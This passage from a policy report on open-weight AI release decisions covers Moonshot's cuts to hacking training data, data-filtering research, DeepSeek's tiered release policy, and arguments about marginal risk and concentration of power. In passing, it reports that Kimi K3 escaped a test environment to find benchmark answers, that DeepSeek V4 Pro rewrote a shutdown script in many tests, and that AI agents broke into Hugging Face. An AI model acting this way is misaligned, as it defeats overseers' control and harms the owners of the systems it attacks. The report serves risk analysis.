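| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% | 19 |

Moonshot's cuts lowered K3.1 Pro's score by 9.5 percentage points, which doubled its failure rate from 9.5% to 19% of tasks. But the published model still scored 47.7 points higher than K3. Without the cuts it would have gained 57.2 points, so they removed about a sixth of the improvement.

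Even that sixth is uncertain. All four percentages match whole numbers of tasks out of 21, as the last column shows, so the test probably had only 21 tasks. In that case, the model completed two fewer tasks with the cuts, a difference that could easily be chance. The improvement over K3, from 7 tasks to 17, is much too large to explain by chance.

The cuts did move K3.1 Pro from just above DeepSeek's open-weight model to just below it. If Moonshot had published the uncut version, people could have downloaded a model that solved about one more task than the best alternative in the table. An attacker who needs one more success can also let the model try a fourth or fifth time.

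The test behind the 81% supplies a known flaw and a hint, so the score does not mean that K3.1 Pro can break into four-fifths of real software. The test's targets may also be easier than those of ExploitBench. K3 ran code of its choosing on a third of Moonshot's tasks but on none of ExploitBench's. All the scores come from Moonshot, and an outside test of the published weights would be stronger evidence than any of them.

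Moonshot deserves credit for training a second version to measure the effect of its safeguard, which developers rarely do. It also said it aims not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). It argued that hacking ability should spread gradually and that open models help defenders too, for instance by letting more organisations check old software that nobody reviews.

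This principle sets a limit that rises as closed models improve. Moonshot said K3.1 Pro was behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. If Moonshot made that a rule, its models would have to stay at least three months behind, but the required lag wouldn't grow as closed models became more dangerous. The word "absolute" also seems to include closed models, so Moonshot could publish a model far ahead of every other downloadable one without breaking its principle.

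Moonshot also had reasons other than ethics to be careful. K3 had drawn scrutiny in August for escaping from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online, and the company was under pressure from Washington. China had also proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools the week before the launch. The cuts don't seem to have hurt Moonshot much commercially. It still reported 65.7% on the coding test Terminal-Bench 4.0, less than a percentage point behind Claude Opus 5.5.

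### Does filtered knowledge stay out?

Filtering hazardous text out of training data has a much better record in biology. In the most direct experiment, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text relevant to biological threats. A quick search flagged documents containing suspicious terms, and a second stage checked those documents more closely. The models trained on filtered data knew much less about the hazardous topics, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

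Researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on text about biological threats. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, more than ten times as many as models protected by methods that developers apply after training. An attacker would need suitable text and more computing power to restore the knowledge.

Resistance is not permanent, though, and a determined group could afford ten thousand training steps on a small model. A filtered model can also still use a hazardous text that someone gives it, so filtering protects best against people who don't know what to look for. Results from a 6.9-billion-parameter model may not carry over to one with a trillion parameters, which might infer some missing facts from related ones.

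Rathi and Radford (2026) found an encouraging trend on that last point in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. To keep more of the useful text, they removed individual words and phrases rather than whole documents. Filtering became more effective as the models got larger. On medical text, the largest filtered model did only as well as an ordinary model trained with thousands of times less computing power. However, their models were much smaller than Kimi K3.

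How well filtering works depends heavily on the quality of the filter. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Anthropic reported that its best filter for weapons-related text removed about a third of a model's advantage over random guessing on a test of harmful knowledge. A developer that says it filtered its training data has therefore not shown that the model lacks the knowledge. To show that, it needs to test the model both before and after someone tries to teach it the knowledge again.

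Moonshot's comparison covers only the model as published, not how quickly an attacker could restore the lost hacking skill by adding security tasks back into the training. Moonshot also made its cuts while building on K3, so the cuts probably didn't affect what K3 had learned in its original training. K3's weights are also public, and the version that solved 90.5% of the tasks shows that someone with enough computing power and suitable exercises could reach that score starting from K3.

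### Why hacking is harder to filter

Text that would help someone build a biological weapon makes up a small part of a model's training data, and most users don't notice when it is removed. Hacking knowledge is harder to remove because it overlaps with ordinary programming knowledge. A programmer fixing a memory error has to understand the same flaw that an attacker exploits, and public security fixes, bug reports and manuals teach both of them. Removing all of this material would make the model worse at coding, the ability that Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba most want to sell.

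Hacking also depends more on skill than on facts. A model building an exploit reads code, runs it, sees what failed and tries something else, sometimes for hours. Reinforcement learning on ordinary software tasks rewards the same persistence. This is the most likely reason K3.1 Pro kept five-sixths of its improvement after Moonshot removed the security material from its data. A filter that missed some of that material could also explain it, but Moonshot had a strong incentive to show a large effect and presumably searched its data with some care.

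Defensive training causes a similar problem. Z.ai rewarded GLM-5.3 for finding security flaws, which helps people repair them, but the model's ability to exploit flaws grew more than the company intended. Alibaba tried to separate defense from attack by removing attack data from Qwen4-Max's training and keeping data on fixing flaws. It has not published the weights or a comparison like Moonshot's, so it is not known whether the attempt worked.

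A hacking model can often look up what the filter does remove. It usually has the target's source code and can read public descriptions of known flaws, much as the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could use a text supplied in the prompt. An attacker can also check immediately whether an exploit works and let the model try again, whereas someone following bad advice in a laboratory may not notice for weeks. If developers rely on filtering, open-weight models may fall further behind in biology but gain hacking ability about as soon as they would have without it.

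## When would DeepSeek's 2026 policy stop a release?

DeepSeek's new policy would most clearly stop an open release if a model matched the leading closed models in a dangerous field such as hacking and the company could not document a margin of safety. DeepSeek could also withhold a weaker model, but only if its own staff judged the remaining risk unacceptable. In a 12-page summary of the policy published on 3 December 2026, the company also promised to keep publishing weights. The policy appears to be the first from a leading Chinese developer that could keep its own models' weights private as the models become more dangerous. But DeepSeek sorts models mainly by comparing them with its rivals' models, so its checks loosen when a rival publishes a more dangerous model.

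### How DeepSeek assesses a model

DeepSeek tests for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation (such as deceiving or persuading people on a large scale) and loss of control. According to *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (赵, 2026), it defines loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably steer, modify or shut down a model. Examples include a model that copies or improves itself, seeks power or resists changes to its goals.

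DeepSeek approves models for its hosted service separately from the publication of their weights. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) points out that a model cleared for the service does not automatically qualify for open release.

In each field DeepSeek asks what the model can do, whether it is inclined to do it, and whether the safeguards available in that channel can make the risk acceptable. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) illustrates inclination by contrasting a model that deceives people with one that could but doesn't. The difference matters for loss of control, where the danger comes from the model's own behaviour. A good disposition is much less reassuring about misuse, because anyone with the weights can train away a model's reluctance to help criminals.

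Before any open release, DeepSeek also runs a guardrail-free evaluation, testing the model in all four fields with the service's filters switched off. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which DeepSeek commissioned, reports that the model rewrote a script meant to shut it down in 40% of the relevant tests without the filters, compared with 12% with them. Concordia AI cautions that the model often recognised these tests as tests, so neither figure is a good guide to how it would behave in real use.

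Switching off filters is a milder test than the malicious fine-tuning that OpenAI carried out on gpt-oss. Tse and colleagues consider it necessary to test a maliciously retrained version of a model before publishing its weights. If DeepSeek only switches off its filters, it will learn what a casual user can get from the downloaded model, but not what a skilled attacker could make it do.

### The three tiers

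DeepSeek then compares the model with both the strongest models that anyone can download and the leading closed models available through an API. Based on this comparison, it places the model in one of three tiers.

| Tier | The model's level in one field | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Red-line analysis, strict safeguards, guardrail-free evaluation and the ethics committee's approval; DeepSeek must also consider a staged release |
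| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | Red-line analysis that finds a documented safety margin, and the ethics committee's approval |

DeepSeek assigns a model a separate tier in each field, regardless of its overall benchmark ranking (TechNode, *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights*, 2026). A model with mediocre general abilities could therefore reach L3 for biology alone.

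In its red-line analysis, DeepSeek assesses how close the model comes to an outcome the company regards as unacceptable. For each hazard, it records the severity, the likelihood, the uncertainty and the risk the release would add, both alone and combined with earlier releases. These details come from 程's *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026), an article from the technology outlet Zhidongxi. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek will not go ahead. It can then pause the release, substitute another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

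For L2 models, DeepSeek says it will prioritize safeguards that still work after release. Apart from filtering the training data, few safeguards do. DeepSeek also counts licence terms and acceptable-use rules among its measures for open models. But it publishes most of its weights under the MIT licence, which does not limit what people use a model for, so any such rules would have to be in a separate document.

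A new AI Science and Technology Ethics Committee makes the decision on L2 and L3 models. It has at least seven members, including a chairperson and two vice-chairpersons, drawn from management and from the security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. The committee may invite outside experts when necessary, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*.

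DeepSeek has also promised to publish a model card, which describes the model, with every general-purpose release. Each card must confirm that DeepSeek assessed the model under the policy, name the risks it covered, summarise the results and give the reasons for publishing. If DeepSeek begins offering a model only through its API, the model's card will be the first place to look for signs that the policy was the reason.

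### Which tier would Kimi K3.1 Pro be in?

Moonshot's exploit test can illustrate the levels in DeepSeek's policy, although the policy doesn't apply to Moonshot. The published K3.1 Pro solved 81.0% of the tasks, and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, the best open-weight model in the comparison, solved 85.7%. On this test alone, K3.1 Pro would be L1. The version that Moonshot trained without removing the hacking material solved 90.5%, which would make it L2, assuming the leading closed models would score higher.

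Moonshot's cuts would therefore have let it skip the red-line analysis and the committee vote, even though the cuts probably made a difference of only two tasks out of 21. To avoid closer scrutiny, a developer has to get its model just below the best open one, which may take only a small reduction in danger.

In a real case, DeepSeek would rely on expert judgement about a whole field, so one small test would not settle a model's tier.

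DeepSeek's V4 Pro 0813 is a more realistic example of L1. Concordia AI compared the model with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Sol, and found that its dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open and closed models in every field. Even so, it could help users find and exploit software flaws, and it beat human baselines on some biology tests. Attackers who adapted their jailbreaks to the model's responses lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. A model rated L1 is therefore less dangerous than one people can already download, but it is not necessarily safe.

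The same assessment found that V4 Pro 0813 was less capable of manipulation than the best models, but clearly more likely than the other models to try to persuade people on harmful topics. Its tier may therefore depend on whether DeepSeek compares capability or risk. It would be L1 for manipulation if DeepSeek compared capability alone, as Yicai Global describes the tiers. But 程 describes L1 in terms of risk, and on that reading the model's greater willingness to manipulate people might put it in a higher tier.

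### How a rival's release changes the tier

A model's tier can fall without any change to the model. Suppose DeepSeek had finished a model in early August 2026 that scored 40% on ExploitBench. The best open-weight score at the time was Kimi K3's 32%, and the leading American models averaged 76.2%, so the model would have been L2 on this test. On 28 August Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which scored 54.4%, and DeepSeek's model would have dropped to L1 that day. DeepSeek could then have published it without a red-line analysis or the committee's approval, although it would have been just as useful to an attacker as before.

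The boundary between L2 and L3 moves in the same way. If a closed-weight developer launches a model that is much better at hacking, an open-weight candidate that had matched the previous leaders falls to L2, and DeepSeek no longer has to document a safety margin.

A reasonable argument for this is that withholding a weaker model protects few people once GLM-5.3 is available to everyone, and that a company with limited time for testing should spend it on models that would add something new. Tse and colleagues similarly recommend the most intensive testing for open models that surpass the best closed models, and lighter checks for those well below that level.

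But a weaker model can add danger if it is cheaper or easier to run. In the UK tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro was less capable than GLM-5.2 but cost far less per attempt, so an attacker who can try many times might prefer it. Tse and colleagues also warn that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases, even when each release looks acceptable by itself. DeepSeek records this cumulative contribution but has not explained how much would be too much.

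The relative tiers also make DeepSeek's caution depend on the least cautious capable developer, as Meta's 2025 framework did. If every open-weight developer adopted DeepSeek's tiers, each advance in dangerous ability would have to pass at least one company's red-line analysis. But a single developer without such a policy could skip that analysis and make the advance, and everyone else could then follow at L1.

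L3 might rarely apply to DeepSeek. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier in general capability. A model that far behind will reach L3 only if it is unusually strong in one dangerous field. The tier can therefore stop DeepSeek from fully catching up, but a model four months behind would normally be L2, however dangerous closed models had become. Only the red lines could make the lag grow as the hazards grow.

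### Are the red lines independent of rivals?

L2 and L3 models do face a limit that is meant to still apply when a rival publishes a model. DeepSeek refers to the red-line categories in the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0, which the nonprofit Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2026. Its red lines cover hacking, biological and chemical harm, large-scale manipulation and loss of control, and match DeepSeek's four fields.

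The first version of the framework, released in July 2025, used "yellow lines" as early warnings that a model needed more protection and oversight. Crossing a red line could lead to restrictions on developing or releasing the model. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes one of the red lines for biology, "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". A model that gives an untrained person usable instructions for making such an agent should count as crossing that line, whatever other companies have published.

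This approach works well for a model that is more capable than any other open-weight model. If DeepSeek trained the first downloadable model able to give those instructions, the model would be at least L2, and the red-line analysis should stop its release. But if a rival had already published such a model, a slightly weaker DeepSeek model that could give the same instructions would be L1, and L1 models don't have to go through red-line analysis. DeepSeek's general promise not to release a model with unacceptable risk might still prevent the release, but the company would have skipped the procedure best suited to finding the problem.

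Yellow lines avoid this because they depend on the model's own abilities. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that when Shanghai AI Laboratory applied the first framework to leading models in 2025, none crossed the yellow line for hacking, but most crossed the one for persuasion. At that time, DeepSeek's tiers would have required extra review of a new open-weight model that led in hacking, even if it was below the yellow line. They would not have required it for a model slightly behind the best open one in persuasion, even if it was well past the yellow line. DeepSeek could fix this by running a red-line analysis on every model that crosses a yellow line, whatever its tier.

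Even a red line can depend on what rivals have released, because "lowering barriers" implies a comparison. If the comparison includes models that people can already download, a second model that offers the same help lowers no barrier. Meta addressed part of this problem in 2026 by measuring many of its scenarios against a world without general-purpose AI. DeepSeek's experts estimate a release's marginal contribution as part of their risk analysis, so they may well take rivals' models into account.

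Red lines are also harder to apply to open weights than to a service. Tse and colleagues, whose framework is a companion to version 2.0, note that many of the original procedures assume a developer can monitor users or withdraw a model. They recommend judging an open release by where people might run it, who might misuse it, what an expert could make it do, and how well society could cope. For example, if DNA suppliers screened their orders more reliably, a model with a given level of biological knowledge would be less dangerous to publish. This approach is reasonable, but two careful panels could use it and reach different conclusions about the same model.

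DeepSeek's policy lists loss of control as a risk. Tse and colleagues left it out of their guidance for open-weight developers, which Z.ai helped to write, because they saw no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse.

### How much depends on judgement?

ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement rather than fixed numerical limits, and has not committed to publishing its full analysis of safety margins for its most capable models. If a model succeeded at a red-line task in 5% of attempts, one panel might consider that a comfortable margin, while another might worry that a patient attacker could cause a disaster by retrying until the model succeeded. Outsiders would see only the summary in the model card and would have no published limit to compare it with.

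Standards in high-risk industries usually require more. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which adapts standards from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, checks whether a company explicitly states the most risk it is willing to accept in each field. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI likewise asks its signatories to set clear and measurable thresholds, as quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). Western companies' policies also differ from one another in how they define their tiers and how much buffer they leave between test results and thresholds, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

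GLM-5.3's level under DeepSeek's policy would have depended on the choice of test. It scored well above Kimi K3 and well below the leading American models on ExploitBench, which would have made it L2. On CyberGym, Z.ai reported a score above those of newer closed models, which would have made it L3. DeepSeek's experts would have had to decide which result better represented hacking ability as a whole, and therefore whether the model needed a documented safety margin. At L2, the policy calls for considering a staged release, which Z.ai carried out anyway before publishing the weights.

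Fixed limits also have problems, because tests become outdated quickly and a developer can train a model to score just under a published limit. Scores are still useful for deciding when to look more closely, which is how Meta uses its results on simple hacking puzzles. DeepSeek could do the same without treating one benchmark as a measure of the risk of a catastrophe.

DeepSeek's own employees make its decisions. Some committee members come from the product and operations teams, which may have reasons to want a release, and the committee doesn't have to include outside experts. DeepSeek requires the teams that evaluate a model to be independent of those that manage its release, which should help, but no outsider can veto a decision. 刘 doubts that companies will strictly enforce their own promises, especially when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

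DeepSeek has nevertheless become more open about its testing. It had earlier evaluated its models' risks to the public internally without releasing the results, according to a South China Morning Post report described in Chang and Hsiao's *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*. In November 2026, Concordia AI published its assessment of V4 Pro 0813, including unflattering findings. DeepSeek paid a fee agreed in advance and could not revise or veto the conclusions. But Concordia AI tested the model only through an API, so its results don't show what an attacker could do by retraining the weights.

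Outsiders can check DeepSeek's tiers more easily than its red-line decisions. Once the weights are public, anyone with enough computing power can test whether the model is weaker than the best open alternative. If it turns out to be stronger, DeepSeek will have to explain its mistake, but people will already have downloaded the weights.

### What have the other Chinese developers promised?

DeepSeek's main Chinese competitors have published less about what would make them withhold a model. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, compiled before DeepSeek's policy came out, lists twelve developers with frontier safety policies, but not Alibaba, Moonshot or Z.ai. The Future of Life Institute compared eight companies in November 2025 and named a safety framework for each of the five American ones, but none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

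| Developer | What it has published or signed | What could keep a model's weights private |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | A policy for its own releases | Unacceptable risk in any of four fields, or no documented margin at L3 |
| Z.ai | International safety commitments, and recommendations written with Concordia AI | Crossing a red line, if Z.ai follows its own recommendations |
| Moonshot | A stated aim for its models' hacking ability | Extending the "absolute frontier" of hacking |
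| Alibaba | A plan to publish models in convenient sizes | Size, with no stated level of danger |

Z.ai has come closest to matching DeepSeek's policy. Like Meta, it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in 2024, when it was called Zhipu AI. These asked companies to set thresholds for severe risks and publish a safety framework. The recommendations Z.ai wrote with Concordia AI (Tse et al.) are stricter than DeepSeek's policy in that they would allow full release only if the risk stayed broadly acceptable even after tampering, whereas DeepSeek could classify a model as L1 because a worse one was already available. However, DeepSeek has promised to apply its policy to its own models, while Z.ai has only advised developers in general.

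Moonshot's aim of not extending the absolute frontier of hacking sets a limit close to the boundary of L3. K3.1 Pro would probably have met that aim with its full hacking ability, since Moonshot ranked even its best model behind closed ones, but DeepSeek's policy would have required a red-line analysis of that version. Moonshot removed some of the hacking ability anyway, so it went further than its aim required. The aim doesn't cover biology, manipulation or loss of control.

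Alibaba has not named a level of danger at which it would withhold a model. On 4 December, TechNode reported that Alibaba had released the weights of a smaller model from the same generation, Qwen4-35B-A3B, as it had said it would.

Chinese companies have also made joint commitments. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* describes one set, which asks companies to assess more carefully how people could abuse frontier AI and to prevent that abuse in high-risk situations. That wording sets no level of danger at which a company would have to withhold a model.

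## Why might a developer publish a model that others call dangerous?

A developer may expect criminals to misuse its model and still think it right to publish the weights. It may believe that criminals already have something as good, that defenders will gain more than attackers, or that leaving strong models with a few companies is more dangerous. The threshold at which a developer considers a model "dangerous" depends on which of these it believes. The last belief casts the most doubt on the hypothesis that developers will withhold weights as hazards grow, because a developer that fears concentrated power has more reason to publish as models improve.

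### Marginal risk

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) judge open models by their marginal risk, which is the risk they add beyond that of closed models and older technology such as web search. If a model only repeats facts about a virus that anyone can find on Wikipedia, withholding it protects nobody and deprives researchers and small firms of a useful tool.

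Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for judging whether open models make a threat worse. An analyst names the threat and who is behind it, establishes how serious it is without open models, and lists the existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models increase the threat, asks how easily new defences could counter the increase, and states the remaining assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues examined seven earlier studies of misuse, and only one covered every step.

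The method doesn't always favour publication. Kapoor and colleagues found that open image generators posed a considerable marginal risk, because people could fine-tune them to make sexual images of a particular person and many of the generators ran on an ordinary phone. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, partly because they knew of no criminals who had successfully used open models for this. They also assumed that defenders would keep better tools than attackers and that stronger models would not change the balance between the two. Those assumptions look much weaker now that GLM-5.3 has built working attacks on Firefox for about $1,000 each. A developer that followed the six steps today could well reach the opposite conclusion about hacking.

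The best reply is that small increases in risk add up. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares this to boiling a frog slowly, and recommends deciding how much risk is tolerable before measuring how much each release adds. Moonshot and Z.ai could each compare a new model with the latest rival, but together Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 raised the score of open-weight models on ExploitBench from 24% to 54% in about two months. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls such comparisons between open-weight releases a slippery slope. Nobody can recall published weights, so the baseline risk for the next developer's comparison can only rise.

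The forum post *Marginal risk is BS* objects to the concept of marginal risk. Suppose three developers each have an independent 80% chance of causing a catastrophe. Any two of them together create a 96% chance, so the third adds only about three percentage points. All three are behaving recklessly, yet each can claim that it adds little risk given what the other two are doing.

Whether a model seems too dangerous to publish can depend on what it is compared with, as OpenAI's biology tests of gpt-oss show. On questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model, and the open-weight DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2 did about as well, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. On this test, publishing gpt-oss therefore added little to what open-weight models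 could already do. But the best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate of human experts' performance, and a developer with a fixed limit on capability might have considered them all too capable to publish.

A developer can keep the marginal-risk argument and avoid most of this problem by comparing its model with a world without modern AI, as Meta began to do for many of its scenarios in 2026. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers do not consistently state whether they use this baseline or one that includes existing AI models. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* finds that some companies' policies let them weaken their safeguards once a competitor releases a similar model with weaker protection.

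A developer that compares its model with existing ones should withhold it if a maliciously retrained copy would give people clearly more help in causing harm than anything else they can get. It should also withhold a model that is no more capable than existing ones but far cheaper or easier to run. Once a rival has published an equally capable and convenient model, hardly any test result would give the developer a reason to withhold its own.

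### Defence and the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how they used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's machines, stole login credentials and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. The agents turned out to belong to OpenAI, which had been testing its models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the intrusion mainly to a research model that OpenAI used only internally.

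Hugging Face wanted AI to help reconstruct an attack from logs of more than 17,000 events. It first tried leading closed models through their APIs, but the logs were full of real attack commands, and the providers' filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines. It finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days, without sending the attackers' data or the stolen credentials outside the company.

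Because of this, Hugging Face advised other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack, but said the incident was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Zuckerberg went further in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, citing the case as evidence that spreading AI with strong security skills will make systems safer, because many more people can find and repair flaws.

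A developer might publish a model so that more defenders can use it. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations, mostly makers of widely used software. Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* (2026) points out that this left out many specialists in medical devices, industrial control systems and regional banking software. The essay argues for independent audits and wider access for researchers, not necessarily for open weights. But published weights would reach those specialists without Anthropic having to choose them.

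Commey (2026) models the defence argument mathematically in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*. Withholding delays only people who cannot get a similar ability another way. A government agency or rich criminal group might steal weights, distil a hosted model or use a foreign one, while a small hospital's security team may have to wait. If a group finds substitutes at a rate of λ a year, the chance that it still has none after t years is e^(−λt). Publishing immediately therefore adds q × e^(−λt) to the group's expected ability at that date, where q is the model's usefulness to the group.

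With Commey's illustrative rates, skilled attackers take 1.05 years on average to find a substitute for a withheld model, and defenders take 1.43. The chance of still having nothing comparable after one year is 39% for the attackers and 50% for the defenders. Publishing a model that is equally useful to both therefore helps defenders more. However, casual criminals have almost no other way to get such a model, so they gain nearly its full value. The best policy can range from permanent restriction to publication with minimal safeguards, depending on the numbers chosen. With Commey's main set of numbers, it is to give selected defenders early access and publish later. Commey's calculations show what the two sides need to find out, but they don't show which side is right because nobody has measured the rates.

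The Hugging Face case is a better argument for publishing models like GLM-5.2 than for publishing stronger ones like Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2 scored only 24% on ExploitBench but was good enough to analyse the attack, because reading an attacker's commands takes less hacking skill than building an exploit. Companies with closed models can also exempt verified defenders from some filters, as Anthropic had begun to do by May. But even with an exemption, Hugging Face would have had to send stolen credentials to another company, and the exemption would have been little use if approval had taken days.

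### Patches are slow, and vaccines are slower

The reply to the defence argument is that AI finds flaws much faster than people can fix them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on 22 May that the company had disclosed an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had patched 75 of them. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers were already so overloaded that they asked Anthropic to report more slowly. Anthropic had yet to disclose another 827 confirmed flaws.

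The number is low partly because many of the flaws were still early in the usual 90-day period for fixing them before they are made public. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) found the data suspicious and criticised Anthropic for withholding details. Organisations that can fix their own code did much better. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, and businesses used a publicly available Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

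Open models can help defenders by drafting patches and checking private code that a company won't send to an outside service. But *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) warns that a cheap model that raises many false alarms can increase the total cost, because people have to check each alarm. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) simulates a contest between attackers and defenders. It finds that each step a defender takes is more likely to succeed than an attacker's, but that the defender loses this advantage because defense takes more steps. Publishing a strong hacking model before defenders can test and distribute fixes quickly is therefore likely to help attackers first.

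Biological attacks are even harder to defend against than cyberattacks, because a software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, whereas a new vaccine has to be developed, tested and manufactured, and people then have to take it. The main reassurance is that making a weapon takes more than knowledge. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that AI gives lone attackers information and help with troubleshooting, but that they still lack the practical skill to carry out the work. Organised groups can pool skills and equipment, so they can do more with the same information.

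Someone who accepts the defence argument should call a model dangerous when it gives attackers more help than defenders can offset in time. This threshold is higher for hacking than for biology, and higher for software with paid staff than for software maintained by volunteers. It would rise as society's defences improved, as in the framework by Tse and colleagues.

Evidence about patching could therefore persuade such a developer to wait. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* (April 2026) opposed general restrictions on open models but conceded that hacking might be a red line past which publishing a model becomes morally doubtful. It asked whether open models were really keeping up in hacking, and how much defenders could fix with months of private access to Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 largely settled the first question four months later. The patching figures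 from May are early, but they suggest a worrying answer to the second.

### Balance of power

In an August 2026 essay for Meta, Zuckerberg argued mainly that the most dangerous course would be for leading companies to train powerful models and keep them for themselves, even in the name of safety. He imagines that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win in court even when wrong, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are today. Likewise, one person with superhuman hacking skills could break into almost any system, but if everyone had those skills, people would use them to secure their systems. He adds that the police and other defenders would have more computing power than criminals, so they could get more out of the same models.

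Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who used to work at Meta, is more worried about control over information. In a 2026 speech at the United Nations, transcribed in Substrate's *On the importance of Open Source AI* (2026), he warned that a few American and Chinese companies could decide what most people learn through AI assistants. He compared restricting access to restricting the printing press in the 15th century and called the dangers of misuse "very widely overstated".

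Recent events give this argument some support. The model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion was one OpenAI had kept internal, so withholding it did not keep the public safe from it. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* describes a less visible abuse of control. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it used a weaker model to answer requests that looked like attempts at distillation, without telling the users, and apologised after researchers objected. A developer cannot secretly make that switch when people run the model on their own machines.

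Critics reply that giving everyone a powerful model also gives it to people who want to do harm. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) argue that the risks of publishing some highly capable models may outweigh the benefits, and look for other ways to achieve the aims of openness. For example, a company can let outside researchers study a model, or give the public a say in how it is used, without publishing the weights.

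Zuckerberg's lawyer example also depends on features that courts have and other conflicts lack, since two sides appear before a judge and each can answer the other. Someone who releases a virus does not have to defeat an opponent with an equally good model. Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* objects that Zuckerberg's essay never explains how to handle "a harm we can't iterate our way out of", such as an engineered pandemic. The columnist discloses having a fiancé who works at Anthropic, but the objection is sound and is the most serious problem with Zuckerberg's argument.

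Spreading a capability can also reduce inequality while increasing the total danger. Commey gives the example of cheap drones in Ukraine, which at first helped the weaker side. Once both armies had them, cheap attacks forced each to pay for expensive defences. Publishing weights also doesn't spread power very evenly. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors for running Kimi K3, so most people will have to use it through a hosting company. They can at least choose between hosts, which they can't do with a closed model.

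A developer that fears concentrated power has to weigh the harm from misuse against the harm from leaving a few companies in control. Both harms grow as AI improves. The developer may therefore publish a model that it would have withheld if the best closed models had been weaker, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

On biology, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta should adjust its strategy "if we begin to see harmful examples emerge". By then, people may have already downloaded the model responsible. He also promised that Meta's independent directors will approve the safety criteria for releases and check each release against them. This is a stricter safeguard, provided the directors set a limit that applies before anyone gets hurt. A developer that fears concentration should also be more willing to withhold weights if outside auditors or strong competitors kept the closed companies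 in check. Zuckerberg expressed this fear himself, but Meta still kept Muse Wonder's weights private two months later.

### Who profits from withholding?

Some defenders of open models doubt that closed companies are sincere about the danger. Werd I/O's *Are frontier models really too dangerous?* raises the concern that such warnings are "great marketing". In Hall's *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubts that restricting American developers would stop malicious people elsewhere from getting comparable models. He also questions leaving the most powerful systems to a few companies.

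Publishing can be too attractive to a company because it gains the commercial benefits while other people suffer the harm from misuse. Commey explains how a sincere company could also withhold too much. It keeps the income from hosting the model whether or not the restriction improves security, while much of the harm falls on defenders who go without the model.

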